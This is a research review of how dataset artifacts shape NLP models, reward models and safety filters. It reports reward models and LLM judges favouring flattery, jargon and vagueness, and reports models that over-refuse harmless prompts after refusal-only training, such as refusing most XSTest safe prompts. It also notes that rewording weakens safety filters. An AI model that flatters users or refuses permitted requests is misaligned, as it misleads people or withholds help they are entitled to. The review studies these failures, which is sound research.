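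On MNLI, the method recovered word overlap, negation and hypothesis length without anyone specifying them in advance. It also found a pattern that spans both sentences: "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. The odds of a contradiction were ten times as high with this pattern as without it, yet neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on it. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT with a method that discounts the patterns it did use. Its accuracy on HANS, where the word-overlap shortcut fails, rose by 12.6 points to 65 percent.

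They also ran the discovery stage on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses for testing reward models. In its safety questions, an apologetic refusal predicted the label every time it appeared. In mathematics, a teacher-like opening line was predictive, as were length and formatting in several other groups. For precise instruction following, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived. This stage didn't involve a reward model, so the results describe only the benchmark. Some of these patterns may not be faults, because a refusal is the right answer to many dangerous requests, just as "amazing" really does express praise. The method also can't find patterns that can't be written as a line of code, such as a preference for certain topics.

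### Guessing the missing question

A model that picks the right option without seeing the question may have inferred the question from the options. Balepur and colleagues looked for this in the reasoning that models wrote before answering. Some of the reasoning was shallow, such as when one model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Another question asked what would best demonstrate a heat-releasing reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, seeing only the options, picked the engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer picked the right answer.

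More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or tried to reconstruct the question. When they reconstructed the question and answered correctly, their version matched the real one 83 percent of the time on ARC and 77 percent on MMLU, compared with 9 and 13 percent when they answered wrongly. The researchers argue that such inference draws on the knowledge the test is meant to measure, so a high score from the options alone need not mean that the test or the model is flawed.

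One question on the Ukrainian exam asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and two of the options are "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Only the first matches the wording of the civil code. Someone who recognizes that wording without seeing the question has shown some knowledge of the law, but not the ability to apply it.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) counts a question as having a shortcut only if models answer it correctly from the options alone and fail to guess what it asked. On TruthfulQA, this criterion cut the share of suspect questions from 83 percent to 6 percent. But the true share could be well above 6 percent, because a model that remembers a question from its training would also "guess" it, and the same audit found 47 percent of the TruthfulQA questions online.

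Inference also explains less of what the fine-tuned classifier did. Given only the answer options, Qwen3-4B scored 23 percent on MMLU-Pro when prompted and 41 percent after training on the options of other questions. Training may have helped the model use knowledge it already had, but much of the 18-point gain probably comes from what the options of different questions have in common, which is where their authors' habits would show.

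### Data that pass the test

A low score is even harder to interpret than a high one. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed why in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, using an artificial version of SNLI. They added one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F), and the pair of words revealed the label.

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
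|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **C in premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E in premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word alone helps predict the label. A model given both sentences can score 100 percent by memorizing the labels for nine pairs of code words, without using the meaning of either sentence.

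Real data contain milder versions of this. Feng and colleagues' hypothesis-only model got 70.1 percent on SNLI. When they added only the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6 percent, a gain equal to 15 percent of the examples the first model had missed. In one example, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". Children near a camera are usually smiling in the training captions, so the model correctly answered "contradiction" without reading that the boy smiled.

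The choice of score can also make a dataset look cleaner than it is. *SEA-NLI* (2026) presents an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures. Two models scored between 21 and 29 percent on it without seeing the premise, and its developers conclude that the data are robust against simple artifacts because guessing should give 33.3 percent. But their score is F1, which combines how often a model is right when it gives a label with how many examples of that label it finds. A model that always answered "neutral", a sensible answer without a premise, would have an accuracy of 33.3 percent on balanced data but an average F1 of only 16.7. A model that uses no information from the input can therefore score lower than these two did.

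Hiding part of the input also can't reveal a missing case. If none of the refund dialogues involves a gift, none of the test examples does either, so comparing the full and partial models won't show that gifts are missing.

A developer might try to repair a leaky dataset by removing every example that a partial-input model gets right. Ovcharov did this to the Ukrainian exam by showing Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options of each question, in eight random orders, and dropping the question if Haiku chose correctly at least five times. This left 8,128 of 11,990 questions, on which Haiku scored 20.4 percent, below chance. Of 18 other models, 14 scored within about three points of what they would get from favoring certain answer positions. But GPT-5.6 scored 51.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3. Ovcharov found no evidence that they were recalling the published exam. When he hid a wrong option and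 asked for its exact wording, Gemini succeeded on only a few questions, and those were no easier for it to answer from the options alone.

The format of the options mattered more than the filter. In LEXam, another set of law questions, the options are phrases such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question. When the question was hidden, the options had no legal content, and models scored at chance.

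## Tests on authors the model has not seen

A partial-input baseline can show that a dataset contains patterns in wording, but not whether they come from one prolific author, most authors or the task itself. When a dataset records who wrote each example, researchers can check this by training a model on examples from some authors and testing it on examples from others.

### Three experiments with authors' identities

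In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant used three crowdsourced datasets: MNLI, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. For OpenBookQA, workers received a scientific fact and wrote a multiple-choice question about it, including the wrong options. For CommonsenseQA, they wrote questions that link two everyday concepts. All the experiments used BERT, a language model from 2018.

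The researchers attached an author code to every training and test example. If authors had no personal habits, the code would not help the model. They then trained the model to identify the author from the example alone, choosing from the dataset's five most prolific authors or "other".

| Dataset | Examples | Authors | Accuracy without code (%) | Accuracy with code (%) | F1 for recognizing prolific authors |
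|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2 | 56.4 | 0.8 for the most prolific |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6 | 55.3 | 0.76 to 0.91 |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9 | 84.5 | Below 0.5 |

The gain on CommonsenseQA could easily be due to chance (*p* is about 0.12). The gain on MNLI is just as small, but the test set is large enough to make chance very unlikely. MNLI's workers wrote a hypothesis for each label, so an author's code alone gives almost no information about the answer. Presumably the model learned that the same wording points to different labels depending on who uses it. Authors were easier to recognize in the two smaller datasets, where a few people wrote most of the examples, including one who wrote 24 percent of OpenBookQA.

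For the third experiment, the researchers made author-disjoint splits, in which no author wrote both training and test examples. They held out each of the five most prolific authors in turn, then five groups of five authors who had written few examples. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a random split of the same size.

| Dataset | One prolific author held out | Five minor authors held out |
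|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −13.5 to +8.2 | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | −3.8 to +7.7 | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI | −3.0 to +4.6 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

Accuracy fell for all five groups of minor authors in OpenBookQA, by 17 points on average. Each test set had only about 45 to 130 questions, so the individual figures are rough, but large drops in all five groups are unlikely to be due to chance. Elsewhere, accuracy fell in about half the cases and rose in the rest.

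Accuracy can also drop because the new author writes harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues moved 10, 20 or 30 percent of each prolific author's test examples into the training set and removed other examples to keep its size constant. If the author's questions were only harder, accuracy should change little. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, it rose quickly by 10 to 20 points for every prolific author. On MNLI it hardly changed, so MNLI's authors seem to differ mostly in how hard their examples are. The researchers suggest that MNLI's size and its more even spread of authors made the model less sensitive to any one of them.

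On the two smaller datasets, the model did learn something specific to each author, but it could have been style, favorite topics or both. OpenBookQA's most prolific author wrote about 1,300 questions and may well have returned to the same subjects. If so, training on some of those questions would help the model answer the others even if the wording varied. The researchers ran this check only on prolific authors, so the largest drops, which were for OpenBookQA's minor authors, could still come partly from harder or badly written questions. Separating style, topic and skill would require several authors to write questions from the same facts, and someone else to rate how difficult those questions are.

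### Measuring authors' mental shortcuts

Authors differ in how much effort they put into an example. Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, measured this while 73 crowdworkers wrote 1,225 multiple-choice questions about short Wikipedia passages. The instructions asked for difficult questions. The researchers recorded time and keystrokes and looked for six signs of a mental shortcut:

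- The author spent little time on the question.
- The author wrote little.
- The first option the author typed was the correct one.
- The answer came from the first or last sentence of the passage.
- The author's questions resembled each other in wording.
- The author copied text from the passage.

None of these signs is a fault in a single question, so the researchers averaged each sign over all of an author's questions and also combined the signs into one score. To see whether the signs reflected a way of thinking, the researchers gave the authors a cognitive reflection test, whose puzzles have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a carpet and a lamp cost $450 together, and the carpet costs $400 more than the lamp. Many people answer that the lamp costs $50, but it costs $25. Among the 49 authors who took the test, the signs correlated moderately with test scores, and the combined score correlated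 most strongly.

The researchers then tried to answer the questions with deliberately limited models. Guessing would get 25 percent right. A model that compared the words of the options with those of the passage and question got 42 percent, as did one that was not given the passage. A model given only the first and last sentences of the passage got 56 percent, and one that was not given the question got 59 percent. These models did better on questions by authors who relied heavily on mental shortcuts.

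Time and effort only weakly predicted how vulnerable an author was to such models. The position of the answer, repeated wording and copying were better predictors. The correlations were much weaker across individual questions than across authors' averages, which suggests that a habit makes an author vulnerable when the author repeats it. The pattern also held for 1,982 questions that other researchers had collected on passages from many sources, except that taking answers from the first or last sentence no longer mattered.

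Malaviya and colleagues looked for circumstances that push authors toward mental shortcuts and found none. The use of shortcuts had correlations of 0.16 or less with longer passages, fewer names in the passage, and more questions already written by the author. But the researchers had asked authors to stop after 32 questions, so fatigue had little time to develop.

They also trained models on questions from the third of authors who showed a given sign most strongly, and tested them on everyone else's questions. Accuracy averaged 85.1 percent across the six signs and the combined score, compared with 87.5 percent after training on the same number of questions from randomly chosen authors. The researchers conclude that models generalize less well from authors who take mental shortcuts. But the test questions differ too. When the authors who take the most shortcuts are all in the training set,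 the test questions come from more careful authors and may be harder.

A third condition mixed all the authors' questions before splitting them, so the same people appeared in training and test. Accuracy there was also 87.5 percent. These figures show no drop in accuracy on unseen authors, although *Cascading Biases* presents its results as a replication of the earlier finding that models do poorly on them. The training sets had only 332 to 415 questions, so the models probably got most of their accuracy from earlier training and had little opportunity to learn any author's habits.

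### Patterns copied from the instructions

An author-disjoint split can't detect a habit that all the authors share, such as one they pick up from the instructions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues found that an average of 60.5 percent of the examples workers wrote for 14 datasets contained the dominant wording pattern of the sample items in the instructions.

Workers sometimes used a question pattern more often than it appeared in their instructions. In Quoref, a dataset about working out whom a passage refers to, 36 percent of the sample questions asked for a name in the style of "What is the name", compared with 57 percent of the training questions and 60 percent of the test questions. In a dataset about the duration of events, all three sample questions began with "How long", as did 88 percent of the collected ones.

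Some of this would happen anyway, because "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration. To estimate how much, the researchers asked ten participants to write questions for these two tasks, with and without sample items. The share of duration questions using "how long" rose from 38 percent without samples to 68 percent with them, and the share of Quoref questions using the name pattern rose from 8 to 32 percent. The number of distinct patterns fell from 10 to 4 for durations and from 9 to 5 for Quoref. These differences are large, though only ten people took part.

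To see how the patterns affect models, Parmar and colleagues trained the language model T5 either on only the examples with the dominant pattern or on the whole training set. The results are average F1 scores over six datasets.

| Model | Training examples | Test items with the pattern | Test items without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | With the pattern only | 52.6 | 44.0 |
| T5-base | All | 53.2 | 48.0 |
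| T5-large | With the pattern only | 54.5 | 50.0 |
| T5-large | All | 54.8 | 53.4 |

The comparison between rows is more useful than the gap within a row, which is weak evidence because items without the pattern might be harder in themselves. Adding the other training examples raised scores by three to four points on items without the pattern and by less than one point on items with it. If the amount of data were responsible, both kinds of item should have gained.

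A seventh dataset, DROP, showed a much larger effect. It tests numerical reasoning, and most of its questions follow patterns such as "How many yards". A specialized model trained only on those questions scored 75.7 on test questions of the same kind and 31.8 on the rest. When trained on the full training set, it scored 78.9 on the rest. Many of the other questions probably call for a name or a date, which questions about yards and touchdowns don't train a model to give.

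The researchers conclude that larger models are generally less sensitive to these patterns. The results support this for T5 but not clearly for BART, the other model they tested. After training on all the data, both sizes of BART scored about five points lower on items without the pattern.

### Why typical cases come to mind first

Psychologists have found that examples constrain what people invent. In *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) gave students 20 minutes to draw new creatures for an imaginary planet. Some students first spent 90 seconds looking at three sample creatures, each with four legs, antennae and a tail. These students gave tails to 37 percent of their creatures, compared with 15 percent for students who saw no samples. They also drew antennae more often, but they did not draw four legs significantly more often.

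In a later experiment, the researchers told some students that examples restrict creativity and asked for creatures as different as possible from the samples. Of those creatures, 53 percent had tails, compared with 16 percent in the group that saw no samples. So asking authors to be original may not undo the effect of sample items. People can also copy an example's omissions. Smith and colleagues describe an earlier study in which designers saw a measuring cup for blind people that had no overflow device, and tended to leave one out of their own designs.

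Authors who see no samples still have to draw on memory. For each category, Banks and Connell (2022), in *Category production norms for 117 concrete and abstract categories*, gave 20 people a minute to name as many members as they could. People named typical members more often than unusual ones and, to a lesser extent, earlier, which matters when an author needs only one case and can stop at the first. The average participant named seven emotions, about a quarter of the 27 that at least two people named. People named different subsets, so extra authors do add cases, but the typical ones recur in almost everyone's list.

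What people consider proper also affects which cases come to mind. *What Comes to Mind?* (Bear, Bensinger and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 400 people read about an invented hobby, "flubbing", and saw how many minutes each of 100 people had spent on it. Some participants learned that flubbing was healthy and others that it was harmful. When asked for the first number of minutes that came to mind, the first group answered 60 on average and the second 34, although the times they had seen followed the same distributions. A formula that multiplies how common an amount is by how good it is fit the answers better than one that adds the two. With multiplication, a case that is rare or bad seldom comes to mind, and one that is both almost never does. Someone writing training examples about refunds would thus think first of an ordinary customer with an honest claim. People who write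 safety data are asked for bad cases, so the effect on them may be different.

Authors may also misjudge what they have left out. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often first or third in English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. An author who checks a dataset by trying to think of missing cases relies on the same memory that supplied the examples, and may wrongly conclude that little is missing.

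None of these psychologists studied people writing training data, so they offer an explanation of the habits in datasets but don't estimate how strong those habits are. *Cascading Biases* comes closest to a direct test, but its correlations leave much of the variation between authors unexplained.

### Current models and preference data

The dataset experiments used models from 2018 to 2020. A search found no tests with author-disjoint splits on current language models or on preference data. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) and *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) test models on people absent from training, but those people rated texts that others had written. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others. Prompts, response styles and labeling rules also differ between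 datasets, so a drop in accuracy can't be traced to unfamiliar authors.

It is unclear whether current models are as sensitive to individual authors as BERT was. The MNLI results suggest that training on a large dataset with many authors reduces this sensitivity, and more pretraining may reduce it too. But when a single language model writes all the training responses, testing on an unseen author requires a test set written by a different model or a person.

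In preference data, the author's identity can also be more informative than it was in any of these experiments. A reward model could label many of the *Olmo 3* pairs correctly just by recognizing which response came from the larger model.

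## Audits of preference and safety data

Preference datasets rarely record who wrote each response, but researchers can still audit them by counting the features that preferred responses have in common. This kind of audit can show that a feature correlates with a label, but not whether a model trained on the data relies on that feature. To find that out, researchers have to edit the model's input or retrain it on changed data, then measure the effect.

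### What preferred responses have in common

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined five features common in text by language models: length, structure (such as bulleted lists), jargon, flattery (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones). They audited 2,500 pairs of responses from Skywork, a collection of preference data used to train many open reward models. When only one response in a pair used a list, that response was the preferred one 65.5 percent of the time. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4 percent.

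The advantage of long responses varies between datasets. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scores how strongly judges favor a trait, with positive numbers for traits they like. Verbosity scores 0.34 in the MultiPref dataset, 0.26 in PRISM and 0.16 in votes from a public site where users compare chatbots. In the data examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2 percent. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people say they want from AI responses with how they rate them. Length had the strongest association with the ratings, although the survey had not asked about it. Longer responses may contain more of what the user needed, so none of these figures shows that judges reward length for its own sake.

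Differences between preferred and rejected responses also tend to appear early. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut off the end of every response in the training pairs, which is close to a partial-input baseline. A reward model trained on complete Skywork responses scored 75.9 percent on RewardBench, a test for reward models. One trained on the first 40 percent of each response scored 76.4 percent, and one trained on the first quarter scored 69.9 percent. On another dataset, training on the first half of each response gave 72.2 percent, compared with 66.0 percent for complete responses.

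This isn't necessarily a fault, since a good answer often shows its quality early. But it suggests that few of the pairs are decided by a flaw near the end, so a reward model trained on them would learn little about answers that start well and go wrong later. If RewardBench also has few such cases, its scores can't be used to detect this weakness.

### Rewriting one feature at a time

Responses with lists may also be better researched or easier to follow, and a count can't separate these qualities from the list itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore made pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote a response to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both. In one pair about exercise, the plain version mentions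 healthy blood pressure, while the jargon version mentions "hemodynamic homeostasis". There were 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged each pair.

The researchers then had four reward models, all trained on Skywork, score the same pairs. Write Δ*s*ᵢ for the score of the version with more of the feature minus the score of the other version in pair *i*. *Skew* is the share of the *N* pairs in which the reward model prefers the version with more of the feature:

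skew = (1/*N*) Σ 1[Δ*s*ᵢ > 0],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. *Miscalibration* is the share of pairs in which the reward model disagrees with most of the human judges:

miscalibration = (1/*N*) Σ | 1[Δ*s*ᵢ > 0] − *h*ᵢ |,

where *h*ᵢ is 1 if most judges preferred the version with more of the feature and 0 otherwise.

A model's choices can have the same skew as people's and still differ on individual pairs. If both choose the flattering version in 50 of 100 pairs, their choices might match on all 100 or on none. The reward models chose flattering responses about as often as people did, yet miscalibration was 40.6 percent.

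Across the experiments, the reward models preferred the structured version 89.5 percent of the time and the longer one 60.1 percent. People liked the structured version about as much, and the reward models' miscalibration was lowest for this feature, at 12.6 percent. Miscalibration exceeded 50 percent for jargon and vagueness, and averaged 39.4 percent over all five features. Three general-purpose models tested as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flattering version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people.

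Some miscalibration comes from the small number of human judges. Suppose 60 percent of all people would prefer one version of a response. A panel of three would still favor the other version about 35 percent of the time, and a reward model that always matched the wider majority would disagree with those panels. The 39.4 percent figure therefore shouldn't be compared with an ideal of zero.

On average, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's preferences on the rewritten pairs and at +0.36 with the reward models' preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify small imbalances in their training data. Part of this amplification comes from how skew is calculated. In the standard formula for preference data, a 65.5 percent chance of winning corresponds to a score advantage of ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64. A reward model that had learned exactly this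 advantage for lists would score the structured version higher in every otherwise identical pair. Its skew would be 100 percent even though it had not exaggerated the advantage, because skew counts any positive difference, however small.

The opposite signs of the two correlations are better evidence of a problem, because this arithmetic can't turn a mild dislike into a preference. The labels don't seem to explain the whole problem, though. For vagueness, the correlation in the training data was close to people's correlation on the rewritten pairs, yet the reward models' preferences differed from people's more than half the time. The models may have learned to reward something that often accompanies vagueness, such as covering many points, or their preference for vagueness may come from pretraining. The published averages also don't show how the four models differ, and reward models can have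 different preferences even after identical training.

### When the user is right

Flattery is harder to audit than length, because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether a user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. They applied this to three human preference datasets: Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data from 2022, user votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which comes from people in five countries. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable response minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

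| Comparisons | Helpful and Harmless | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the common explanation that human judges teach models to flatter. The overall margins are small, and in two of the three datasets the judges favored agreement more for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. The exception is Chatbot Arena, whose voters favored agreement most strongly when the user made an invalid moral claim.

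The researchers point out that data can teach flattery even if the user is right in every example. "Agree when the user is right" and "agree with the user" fit such data equally well, just as the receipt and politeness rules both fit the refund dialogues. Only pairs in which the user is wrong and the preferred response corrects them can distinguish the two rules.

In a controlled experiment, the same researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, on scores from an automated judge whose instructions either emphasized or played down a value such as empathy or supportiveness. After 1,000 training steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasized the value than when they played it down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. When they drew values at random, some raised the rate and others lowered it.

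### Adding counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct their reward models with new pairs. They took Skywork pairs in which neither response had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected response, and left the preferred response unchanged. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena.

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for flattery.

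The researchers attribute the increases to overcorrection, as one would expect from how they built the pairs. The feature always appears in the losing response, so the pairs support the rule "lists are bad" as well as the rule "lists are bad where prose would do". The editors of IMDb reviews who flipped every label made a similar mistake. A better set would also include pairs in which a list helps and the response containing it wins.

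Because the researchers changed the data and trained again, this experiment shows that examples can weaken a reward model's preference for jargon and vagueness. It doesn't show that the original examples created the preference. Testing that would require training the same models from the start on Skywork data with the imbalance removed.

### An audit of Anthropic's data from 2022

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset has two parts, which crowdworkers produced under different instructions. For the helpful part, workers asked a model for advice or assistance and chose the more helpful of two responses, considering quality, completeness and accuracy. For the harmless part, they tried to make the model say something harmful and marked the more harmful of two responses. Anthropic left "harmful" undefined to get more varied conversations.

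Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited this dataset in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* and found that the workers had understood their task in very different ways. Some asked about violent crimes, while others asked whether time flows only forward or what one would write with alphabet soup.

The auditors also read 4,200 of the roughly 42,000 responses that workers had preferred as less harmful. They considered only 11.8 percent acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5 percent were unhelpful, for example because they were nonsense, repeated the question or said that the model didn't understand. The remaining 43.7 percent were harmful and had been preferred only because the alternative was worse. One person classified each response, so a second reader might have classified some differently.

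The workers did what Anthropic had asked, so few of these labels are wrong. But when both responses are harmful, the pair contains no good refusal to show the model what it should have said. A reward model can still correctly learn from such a pair that one response is less harmful than the other. The missing refusal becomes a problem when a developer also uses the preferred responses as demonstrations, the first step in the training recipe that Chehbouni and colleagues followed. In the harmlessness part of the data, more than four in ten of those demonstrations would be harmful.

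"Muslim" and "Jewish" also appear more often in the harmless part, and "old", "young" and "American" in the helpful part. This is probably because workers who want to provoke a model turn to prejudice about religion and ethnicity, while people who want advice often mention someone's age.

To see what models learn from these data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models that had no extensive safety training. The training data were the helpful part alone, the full dataset, or the full dataset without conversations whose prompts contained any of 50 identity terms. They then tested the models on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous, with unsafe prompts for contrast. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model refused.

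| Prompts | Training data | GPT-2 large | Pythia 2.8B | OPT 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Helpful part | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Safe | Full dataset | 33.7 | 16.0 | 26.0 |
| Safe | No identity terms | 23.2 | 17.2 | 21.4 |
| Unsafe | Helpful part | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Unsafe | Full dataset | 61.2 | 44.2 | 62.5 |
| Unsafe | No identity terms | 49.2 | 39.3 | 59.3 |

A second test used XSTest's prompts about discrimination, with each of the 50 identity terms inserted. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92 percent of the safe prompts about African Americans and 88 percent of those about Hispanic people, compared with 30 percent for "young" and 20 percent for "older". Removing the conversations with identity terms from training reduced refusals for almost every term.

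This comparison changes the data, so it is better evidence than the word counts. But the filter also made the training set smaller, and GPT-2's refusals of unsafe prompts fell by about as much as its refusals of safe ones. Some of the improvement is probably because the model became less likely to refuse any prompt. Removing the same number of conversations at random would have shown how much.

The refusal rates are also uncertain. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear when a model apologizes for not understanding. The word "sorry" appeared in 20 percent of GPT-2's responses after training on the full dataset and in 0.1 percent after training on the helpful part. Many of these apologies may imitate the unhelpful responses that workers had preferred.

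The audit describes data from 2022 and its effects on small, old models, so it isn't evidence about current assistants. But old data stays in use. Chehbouni and colleagues counted more than 200 models trained on this dataset.

### Refusals in the data for safety filters

Besides training a model to refuse, developers often train a separate filter that flags harmful prompts and responses. In the filter's labeled training data, safety-trained models often write the harmless responses and models without safety training write the harmful ones, so the labels correlate with the type of model that wrote each response.

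*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports how refusals are labeled in two widely used datasets. WildGuardMix has 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, of which 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.58 percent) are labeled "harmful".

Most of the "harmless" labels on WildGuardMix's refusals are presumably correct, since a refusal normally does no harm. But a filter that recognizes refusals and one that recognizes harmlessness would give identical answers on these examples, so the examples don't determine which of the two a filter learns.

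Aegis2, another dataset for training filters, instead supplements its data with 5,200 safe responses written by the model Gemma 2 27B. Some refuse directly, while others offer another kind of help, explain the possible harm or steer the conversation to a safer topic. A filter trained on them can learn from more kinds of safe responses, although a single model wrote them all.

These counts describe datasets and don't show how filters behave. Experiments have shown that changes in wording can weaken safety filters as well as models' refusals. Measuring how much of that weakness comes from the labels would require training the same filter with and without varied responses like those in Aegis2. Comparing existing filters is less informative because they also differ in their base models and other training data.

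### Templates and near-copies

Much of the open data on safety comes from a few people or a few sentence patterns. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi et al., 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. About half contain prompts written by hand, usually by the researchers who published the dataset. Another 26 consist of templates filled in by a program. One of these, HolisticBias, combines 26 sentence templates with about 600 descriptions of people to produce 459,800 test cases.

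Language models, most often some version of GPT-3.5, wrote all of the text in 21 of the 102 datasets published since 2023. New datasets also don't always bring in new authors, because researchers reuse each other's prompts. In 2024, 34 of 59 new datasets took some or all of their material from older ones, compared with 10 of 43 the year before. One of them, QHarm, comes entirely from Anthropic's 2022 data.

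Very few of the 144 datasets contain natural conversations between users and models, and 113 are only in English. Most are meant for testing models, and only six consist of good conversations for training. The review covers public data, so companies' private collections may be more varied, but they can still have gaps. Claude's safety data, for example, once consisted mostly of chats, which don't cover work with tools.

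A large dataset can also contain the same request many times. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared every pair of requests in AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests used to test whether models refuse. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45 percent were near-copies of another request, and at 0.99, over 11 percent were almost exact copies. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11 percent were unique, compared with nearly 94 percent of an equally large sample of grade-school math problems. HarmBench, a newer set of harmful requests, had far fewer copies, with 16 percent duplicates at the same threshold, compared with 3.5 percent of the math problems.

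Short requests with the same opening can score as similar even if they are for different things, so the 0.85 figures may overstate the problem. Shared openings are less likely to explain the near-copies at 0.95 and above.

Copies of a request make a test result look more precise than it is. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of 500 harmful requests. If the requests are independent, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points. If they are 50 requests in ten versions each, and the model treats all ten versions alike, the margin is about 8.3 points. When developers split a dataset into training and test sets, copies can also end up in both, so the model may already have seen a version of the test request.

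### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

A model over-refuses when it turns down a harmless request. Often the request contains a word that also appears in harmful ones, as when a programmer asks how to kill a computer process. If every safety example with the word "kill" is about violence, then "refuse requests for violence" and "refuse requests that mention killing" fit the examples equally well. To distinguish the two rules, the data must include harmless uses of the word.

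López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, tested how much such examples matter. They wanted Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to refuse requests for political manipulation but keep answering ordinary questions about politics. In one run, they trained it only on manipulative requests, each paired with a refusal. The model then refused 84.8 percent of new manipulative requests, up from 9.5 percent, but it also refused 74 percent of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, which aren't about political persuasion, up from 2 percent. Because every training example was a refusal, a model that refused everything would fit the data perfectly.

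In another comparison, the researchers added 4,986 harmless requests, with answers, on the same topics as the manipulative ones. They tested the resulting model on 1,539 new pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless request. Refusals fell from 32.9 to 4.2 percent for the harmless requests and from 91.9 to 87.7 percent for the harmful ones. The model answered 443 more harmless requests and 64 more harmful ones. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much damage those 64 answers could do.

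López-Ávila and colleagues also found that a common way of producing refusal data discards difficult cases. The method gives the model each harmful request with an added instruction to refuse, then keeps the response only if it is a refusal. This removed 8,009 requests, about a fifth of the total, probably including many that the model was most inclined to answer. The effect is similar to an author discarding unusual cases. After repeated attempts with stronger instructions, only 79 requests still had no refusal. The researchers don't claim that the recovered requests improved the final model, and nearly all their results come from one model and one topic.

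Editing prompts can test whether a trained model reacts to single words. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, added a sexual, abusive or violent word to harmless prompts that the model Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. Refusals rose by 37 percentage points more than when they added a neutral word. But in nearly every refusal the model treated the added word as part of the request, so it may have been reacting to a change in meaning.

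Their other test on harmless prompts avoids this problem. The researchers took prompts that a model had wrongly refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no harmful associations. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points. The models were therefore sensitive to particular words even when the meaning stayed the same. The experiment doesn't show which training examples, if any, made them so.

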